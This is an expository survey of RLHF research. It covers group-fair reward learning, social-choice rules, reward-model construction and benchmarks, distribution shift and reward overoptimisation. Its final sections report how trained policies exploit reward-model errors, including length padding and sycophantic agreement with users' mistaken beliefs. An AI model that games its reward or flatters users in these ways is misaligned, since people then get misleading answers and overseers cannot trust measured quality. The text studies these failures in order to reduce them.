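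Learning a separate reward for each group can help because a reward model trained on pooled preferences can misrepresent a minority. When two simulated groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of the choices made by one of them. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a policy trains on a pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

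They first tested max-min training by having GPT-2 write film reviews for a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. One review could please both groups, so this test didn't require a compromise.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows average win rates across the three pairs. Group B is the minority when the groups differ in size.

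| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The users in the max-min experiment came equally from both groups, so it is fairer to compare max-min with the pooled reward for equal groups than with the one trained on ten-to-one data. The gain for group B is then about 4 points instead of almost 12, and the gain for group A is about 1 point. With only 50 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

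Max-min also requires a way to compare scores between groups. A group's choices determine its rewards only up to an added constant, and that constant can change which group counts as worst off. In the grant example, leaving out the grant scores 0 for everyone and mentioning it scores −1 for the high-income group, so the best max-min policy leaves it out. If we instead set each group's favourite answer to 0, mentioning the grant still scores −1 for the high-income group, but leaving it out scores −10 for the low-income group. Without a KL penalty, the best max-min policy would mention the grant in ten answers out of eleven.

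The choice of groups matters too. If the developer divides students by age instead of income, the interests of low-income students may have little effect on any group's average. Once a group has its own reward, max-min protects it equally whether it contains 1% or 50% of users. Developers can instead fix a weight for each reward in advance, but then they have to justify the weights. *MPO* (2025) shows that max-min generalises this fixed-weight approach.

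### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues avoid scores altogether. In Nash learning from human feedback, a preference model receives a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

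This policy is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If the policy wrote only brief replies to the professor, an opponent who wrote warm ones would win two thirds of the time. If it writes each kind a third of the time, every opponent wins half the time. With a KL penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium.

Nash learning also responds less abruptly to small changes in the population. Suppose 36% of annotators share Chloe's ranking, 32% share Ana's and 32% share Ben's. A policy that maximises the pooled reward writes only brief replies, although 64% of annotators prefer warm replies to brief ones. If 36% share Ben's ranking and 32% share Chloe's instead, the policy writes only formal replies. The Nash policy writes 36% brief, 28% formal and 36% warm replies in the first case, and 36% brief, 36% formal and 28% warm in the second.

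Munos and colleagues developed the Nash-MD algorithm to find the equilibrium. It samples one response from the current policy and a second from a blend of the current and reference policies. The first response's reward is its probability of beating the second, as estimated by the preference model, minus a KL penalty. They prove that, for an idealised policy with a separate probability for each response, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

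On a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained by RLHF 59.8% of the time. The opponent used in training mattered, since a policy trained only against the reference model won just 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues say this was not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the learned preference and reward models may have differed in quality. The experiment also didn't test whether the policy served people with different tastes.

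Nash learning needs only ordinary comparisons and is most useful when preferences form cycles. It does not help a minority when there is a clear majority. Since 80% of users prefer answers without the grant, the Nash policy never mentions it, and would still leave it out if only 51% did. The method also doesn't give the developer a reward for scoring single responses. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents a later algorithm, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) presents a version that accounts for risk.

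### Choosing a rule by its properties

Social choice theory, which economists and political scientists developed to study voting, is about how to combine people's rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose a rule deliberately, because different rules can give very different results. Here is the paper's example of 23 voters, applied to the three replies.

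| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Brief | Formal | Warm |
| 4 | Brief | Warm | Formal |
| 9 | Formal | Warm | Brief |
| 4 | Warm | Brief | Formal |
| 2 | Warm | Formal | Brief |

Three common rules choose three different winners:

- **Borda count:** Each first place earns two points and each second place one. Warm wins with 25 points, ahead of formal with 24 and brief with 20.
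- **Instant runoff:** Warm has the fewest first places and drops out. Brief then beats formal by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs:** The majorities form a cycle, so the rule ignores the narrowest one, brief over formal. Formal wins because it beats warm, and warm beats brief.

A Bradley-Terry reward would favour warm, as the Borda count does. Every rule has drawbacks. Arrow's theorem of 1951 applies to rules that rank three or more options, whatever the voters' preferences are. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person's preferences must always decide the outcome.

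In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward learning against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward scores that response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some available reward can do so. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses violate both axioms.

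A small example based on their proof shows how a reward can contradict a unanimous preference. Four answers differ in detail and accuracy.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |
| Short, revised | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Sixty percent of annotators give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3. The other 40% give detail a weight of −1 and ignore accuracy. Everyone prefers the revised short answer to the original, the first group because it is more accurate and the second because it is less detailed. But if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.19 and accuracy a weight of 0.13. The revision then loses 0.0019 for detail and gains only 0.0006 for accuracy, so it scores below the original. This happens because the same two weights must also fit the much larger disagreements about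 the other answers, and those disagreements determine the weights.

The Bradley-Terry model would preserve unanimous preferences if it had a separate score for each response. A flexible neural network might therefore violate the axiom less often than a weighted sum does, though Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such networks.

Their alternative counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority. It ranks the response with the highest count first, if some weighted sum of features can produce that ranking, and fills the remaining places likewise without contradicting any unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms. It requires the majority's choice for every pair, which a developer can estimate from a sample, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability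 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reports an algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

Other axioms address different failures, such as when adding near-copies of one response changes the Borda counts of all the others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can satisfy an axiom that rules this out.

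Axioms make the choice of rule explicit, but people can disagree about which axioms matter. A rule that satisfies majority consistency would still leave the grant out of the chatbot's answers. A ranking also doesn't determine how large the gaps between rewards are, and these gaps affect the policy in KL-penalised training.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that select several responses, which a model could combine into one answer. One line about Pell Grants would barely inconvenience high-income students and would still give low-income students the information they need. Unless annotators can choose this compromise, their comparisons can't show that people would accept it.

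## How are reward models built and tested, and how do they fare on unfamiliar text?

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, either to output a number directly or to write a judgement first. The reward model then has to score responses that no annotator has seen, because reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones.

### Numbers and written judgements

The first design, which Ouyang and colleagues used, is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. It reads the prompt and response only once, so scoring is fast.

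In the second design, the language model keeps its ability to write. It receives the prompt, one or more responses and instructions, writes a critique, and ends with a score or a choice. Some of these models first break the request into a rubric, a list of separate checks. For the student's email, the rubric might check whether the reply acknowledges the delay and whether it names a new deadline. A developer can read the critique, but its reasons may not be what determined the verdict. Writing the critique is also slow, since 300 tokens take 300 steps of generation.

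In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared one of their own 8-billion-parameter models of the first kind with a vote among many strong language models. The vote scored higher on two benchmarks of objectively correct answers (89.6% to 87.2% and 87.8% to 83.4%). The small model scored higher on the other five, including one based on chatbot users' preferences (79.8% to 75.7%). Written judgements therefore seem most useful when the task is to work out whether an answer is right. The two methods weren't independent, though, because the same language models had helped to label the small model's training data.

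### Building Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all of the first kind. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of them. In an early test, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons gave no improvement over the first model.

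The first stage of filtering had eight rounds and covered fewer than a million comparisons. Each round worked roughly as follows:

1. Language models describe each comparison, including the type of task, how controversial it is and what a good answer needs.
2. Annotators label some of the comparisons with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision.
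3. The team trains a reward model on comparisons that language models have labelled, then tests it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each human-labelled comparison, a program looks for similar ones without a verified label. It retrieves eight if the reward model chose wrongly, but only one if the model gave the right choice a probability of 90%.
5. Language models label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones as examples in their instructions.

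The second stage used no human annotators. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on the human labels. A comparison could be kept if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. The final training set had 26 million comparisons. In an experimental version, the team also trained on the discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

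Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. The total was around 100,000 labels, less than 0.5% of the final data. After eight rounds on an early version of the data, the average benchmark score was 72.2 without filtering, 74.2 when only models did the filtering, and 79.0 with human guidance. The benefit of human labels depended on what annotators had to work with. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and 3.2 with search engines and other tools.

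This kind of filter can also remove real disagreement. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer response A to B, and the filter discards four fifths of the labels that favour B. The remaining labels favour A by 10 to 1, so the learned reward gap is 2.30 instead of 0.69. Reversing those labels instead of discarding them would increase the gap to 2.64. Best-of-N sampling would select the same response in all three cases, but a policy trained with a KL penalty would move too far towards A if the labels were discarded or reversed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences. Their annotators also discarded comparisons that they couldn't decide.

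### Choosing which pairs to label

If human labels are this valuable, it makes sense to choose the comparisons carefully. Sun and van der Schaar describe a common method, uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs where the reward model's prediction of the winner is least certain. But the prediction may be uncertain only because the two responses are nearly identical, in which case a label adds little information.

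Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead use Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels would determine the reward model's weights. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and let $p_i$ be the predicted chance that the first one wins. The Fisher information is the matrix

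$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

With a single feature whose weight is 1, a pair contributes $p(1-p)d^2$:

| Difference in the feature | Predicted preference | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The first pair is too similar to reveal much about the weight, and the result of the third is nearly certain in advance.

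With several features, Shen and colleagues choose the batch of pairs with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, a criterion called D-optimality. Suppose politeness and detail both have a weight of 1. If each of two pairs differs by 2 in politeness alone, the determinant is zero because neither pair contains information about detail. If one pair differs by 2 in politeness and the other by 2 in detail, the determinant is 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18. There are too many possible batches to check them all, so the program estimates how much each pair adds to the determinant of the whole pool and selects the pairs that add the most. For a neural network, it treats the inputs to the final layer as the features.

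Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods using responses from three open models, with existing reward models in place of annotators. D-optimal selection was the most efficient, and its results varied least between runs. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. But the method depends on good features. If the network represents a true answer and a false one identically, their $d_i$ is zero, and the method will never select them for comparison.

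A developer can also choose which responses to generate for labelling. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) show in *PILAF* that when both responses come from the current policy, the update that best fits the comparisons can differ from the one that most improves the policy. Their theoretical remedy is to generate some pairs by taking one response from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version closer to the reference policy. If the policy gives responses A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the reference is uniform and $\beta = 1$, the exaggerated version gives them 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time. The other version gives each a third of the time. The method would draw 58 per cent of pairs from these two versions and the rest from the policy itself. Feng and colleagues prove that, with this sampling, the two updates point in the same direction, apart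 from a second-order error.

A simplified version reduced labelling and computing costs by over 40% in training Llama 3.1 8B with repeated rounds of DPO. The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the result, so the experiment shows that the method efficiently learns the preferences of a single scorer, one more consistent than human annotators.

### Benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, contains 2,985 pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning. Leading models soon scored above 90%, and Liu and colleagues found that gains beyond about 80% did not consistently carry over to other tests. The language-model vote in this table is the one described earlier.

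| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot users' preferences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Best earlier open model, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Vote by language models | 93.9 | 83.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 |

The two Skywork models are only 3 points apart on RewardBench but 21 points apart on correct answers.

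*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations with chatbots, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six categories, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among right ones. Otherwise, training would push the policy towards one correct colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

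Malik and colleagues report scores for the best single-number reward model, a judge that uses rubrics, and a general-purpose language model.

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | LMUnit (72 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
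| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

Newer language models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the last column no longer shows what such judges can do. The experimental Skywork model with reversed labels scored 86.5. Some later studies use the benchmark differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, asks judges to pick the best of four responses and therefore leaves out the ties, so its averages are not comparable with these.

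### Does a better score mean a better policy?

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 are usually better at choosing among finished responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

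The relationship was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on similar data raised that to 60.3. PPO did about as well as DPO with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark, provided they matched the policy's training. If a reward model came from a different base model, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, the resulting policy was much worse, even when the reward model had a top score. The team therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the finished model.

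Results from Liu and colleagues' own experiments agreed more closely with the benchmark. They trained a Llama policy and a Qwen policy with four reward models and averaged the results of four chat tests.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| First Skywork, Llama 8B | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| First Skywork, Gemma 27B | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
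| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The policies rank in the same order as the reward models. A Llama reward model produced the best Qwen policy, so using different base models for the reward model and the policy isn't always harmful. But the second and third reward models score almost the same on RewardBench 2, while the Llama policies trained with them differ by nearly 4 points. The first reward model scored 47 points above random guessing on the benchmark, but training with it left the Llama policy worse than it was after SFT.

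Other studies found that benchmark scores predicted policy quality even less well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two judges that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.

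A benchmark can miss such a collapse because it uses a fixed set of responses, mostly from other models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) instead makes its predictions from the policy about to be trained. In three training runs, the researchers predicted how a trusted reference reward would change if they switched to each of three new reward models rather than keeping the old one, and then made the switches. All 18 predictions got the direction of the change right. The size was harder to predict, and one new reward model led policies to add over three times as many headers as expected.

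*PoEM* (2026) combines policies trained on several reward models to predict the policy that training on another reward model would produce. It used policies trained on five smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 models to approximate the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter one. For 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to that policy than a second training run with the same reward model was. The method requires similar reward models, so it would be less useful for one trained on very different preferences.

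### New prompts, new responses and new standards

Text can be unfamiliar to a reward model because the prompts or the responses have changed since training. Even when the text is familiar, people may no longer want what earlier annotators wanted.

How much accuracy a reward model loses on new prompts depends on how far their topic is from its training data. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models trained on general chat lost 13 points of accuracy on maths and code, while those trained on maths did no better than guessing on chat and code.

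Unfamiliar responses can be a problem for reward models even if the prompts stay the same. The chat-trained models lost 9 points when the responses were paraphrases or translations. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* and found that reward models were more sensitive to the responses. The models' confidence also became a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

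Reinforcement learning causes this second shift by itself, because it changes the policy that writes the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested reward models on responses from a Llama 3 model before and after several rounds of DPO. DPO's implicit reward was consistently less accurate than an explicit reward model, both in this test and when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator also failed under this kind of shift once they stopped updating it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that distribution shift is a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model still works, but a good policy doesn't repair the reward model.

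A change in human standards is different because it makes old labels wrong. Suppose a reward model matches annotators in 80% of comparisons, and people then reverse their preference in a fifth of all comparisons, perhaps because they have tired of long answers. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it now matches people in only 20% of the reversed comparisons, and its overall accuracy drops to 68%. A model that had learned the old preferences perfectly would get every reversed comparison wrong.

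Measuring this would require people to label the same pairs again years later. The closest evidence comes from comparing groups of annotators with different aims. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on votes by chatbot users and another on public data from annotators who judged harmlessness. In a separate test, the first model's choices matched 69.4% of the user votes and the second's matched 41.9%, which is worse than random guessing. The prompts in the two training sets also differed, so the annotators' different standards can't account for the entire gap.

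Updating a reward model to a new standard may not take many labels. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds rewards from 130 labelled examples per category of RewardBench. But the developer first has to notice that the standard has changed, and can't learn this from more labels made under the old instructions.

### A small average error and a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied how a reward model's average error relates to regret, the reward a policy loses because it trained on the wrong scores. They proved that a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but how small it has to be depends on the training data. For any fixed error, however small, there are realistic training datasets for which the learned reward has that error and still leads to a bad policy.

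In one example, the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model is exactly right about two of them.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Rare and harmful | 0.1% | −5 | 10 |

The learned reward of the rare answer is wrong by 15 points, but only one answer in a thousand is of this kind, so the average error is 0.015. If we draw random pairs of answers from the reference policy and leave out ties, the reward model orders 99.6% of them correctly. It would look excellent on a benchmark made from these answers. Yet the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the share of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which turns one bad score into a bad policy:

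| $\beta$ | Share of the rare answer | True reward after training | True reward if the scores had been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 92% | −4.55 | 0.73 |

The reference policy has a true average reward of 0.49. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty prevents the harm but also nearly all of the improvement. With $\beta = 2$, the policy is already worse than before training. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that the kind of penalties used in RLHF do not remove the problem.

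The rarer an answer, the larger the mistake that a given average can hide. An answer that appears once in a million times could be wrong by 15,000 points with the same average error of 0.015. Real reward models rarely make errors that large, and a training algorithm that works by sampling might never come across such an answer. The theorem shows that a good average can't rule out a bad policy, but it doesn't tell us how often one will result. The differences between Malik and colleagues' two tests fit this account. Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the original responses, where a benchmark is informative, while PPO can move much further away. (How errors grow as optimisation continues is the subject of the next section.)

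### Fresh labels and uncertainty estimates

One remedy is to keep labelling the policy's latest responses. In the example, 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy would contain only about two of the rare answers. Once training with $\beta = 2$ has raised their share to 10%, 100 pairs would contain about 20, and annotators could quickly correct the score. Training makes the reward model's most harmful mistakes common and therefore easy to find. The policy may then move towards a different overrated answer, so the developer has to repeat the process.

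Fresh data is expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new responses to their prompts, but their budget could not cover it at the scale they wanted. Skywork-Reward-V2 therefore learned from other models' existing responses, and a developer who uses it to train a new policy would have to collect fresh labels separately. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) tries to avoid this expense by improving the reward model with the policy's responses and the reward model's own scores. This might make the scores more consistent, but without new human judgements it can't reveal that people dislike something the reward model confidently scores highly. Even new human labels correct only the mistakes that annotators notice.

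Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is, which can be done with Fisher information, and lower the scores supported by little evidence. In the earlier example with one feature, 100 pairs that each contribute 0.42 to the Fisher information give the weight a standard error of 0.15. The standard error of the reward difference between two responses is then 0.31 if their features differ by 2, and 3.1 if they differ by 20.

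Suppose we subtract two standard errors from every score in the example with the harmful answer, and only that answer has a noticeable standard error. If its standard error is 6, its score falls from 10 to −2, and the policy almost never gives it. If the reward model underestimates the standard error as 1, the score is still 8, and with $\beta = 1$ the policy gives the harmful answer 62% of the time. The method fails when the reward model's score is wrong but its estimated standard error is small, for instance because the model represents a harmful answer almost exactly like a good one.

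Benchmark results are weak evidence of whether such estimates are reliable enough, because they measure the reward model's accuracy rather than the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6% on the first RewardBench for a Bayesian reward model, against 93.1% for an ordinary Skywork model of the same size. Liu and colleagues found that several modified versions of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, including one that predicts a range of scores, had lower average accuracy than the original. A better test would be whether the reported uncertainty rises on responses the reward model gets wrong, especially those from a policy trained to score well on that model.

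The two remedies work best together. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from image and text classification to detect unfamiliar prompts and responses, and a developer could send the flagged examples to annotators. Some of the labelling budget should still go to randomly chosen responses from the current policy, because a detector can't flag errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

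## Why do models learn to exploit a learned reward, and what reduces it?

Training on a learned reward makes its errors matter more, because the highest-scoring responses tend to be those that the reward model overrates. If training goes on long enough, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. This is called overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any response that scored well, whatever the reason for its score, so a policy can learn to exploit these errors without any intent to cheat.

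### Selecting for errors

Suppose a response has true quality $X$ and the reward model adds an independent error $Z$, where both are normally distributed with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

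If both variances are 1, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. The best-scoring of 10 responses scores about 2.2 points above average and is about 1.1 points better. The best-scoring of 1,000 scores about 4.6 points above average and is about 2.3 points better.

Errors like these mean that half of the apparent improvement isn't real, but they never make quality fall. Quality falls only if the link between score and quality breaks down among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then produce answers far longer than any the annotators saw. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding raises the score without adding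 information.

### The overoptimisation curves

To measure this effect, Gao and colleagues needed the true reward at every stage, and human labels would have cost too much. In place of people, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

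They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N sampling, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The average gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend, and therefore most of $\beta$, to scores that no longer reflect quality when responses are unfamiliar.

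The table shows the best-of-N curve for invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. It uses $1.2d$ as the proxy score because proxy scores in the experiments rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 0.66 |

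The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse answer than choosing from 10, although its measured score is more than twice as high.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. A better reward model can therefore be trained against for longer, but quality still falls eventually.

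Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers warn that these trends may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

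One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 explained what a pothole is and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The gold model is therefore an imperfect substitute for people. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not any difference between those labels and what people want.

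### What later work added

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. Its theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses and provides no information about the rest, so no learning method can do better than to pick the best of those $2M$. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way.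 Together, they give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more units of divergence.

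The same study tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, $\log M$ did just as well, and $M$ explained 57%. The square root had a clear advantage only for the larger proxies. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so they don't show whether the formula holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy or when people supply the labels.

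Proxy scores are also a bad basis for comparing reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared three reward models in a best-of-N test with up to 405 responses. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored its own choices highest, but the gold model scored those choices lowest.

### Length, agreement and confidence

Length is the best-documented bias. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's benefit over supervised fine-tuning. Longer answers may have been more useful, or the evaluations may have had the same bias as the reward. Singhal traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which easily pick up on length in preference data.

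Even a small bias in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but the reward model scores long ones half a point higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{5}$, or about 148. If the reference policy writes long answers 10% of the time, this policy writes them 94% of the time.

Correcting for length doesn't remove the other errors. In the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

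Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions from users with mistaken beliefs. The model scored a well-written answer that endorsed the mistake higher than a short, truthful correction 95% of the time. A truthful answer that also explained the mistake helpfully usually scored higher than the agreeable one, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher almost half the time.

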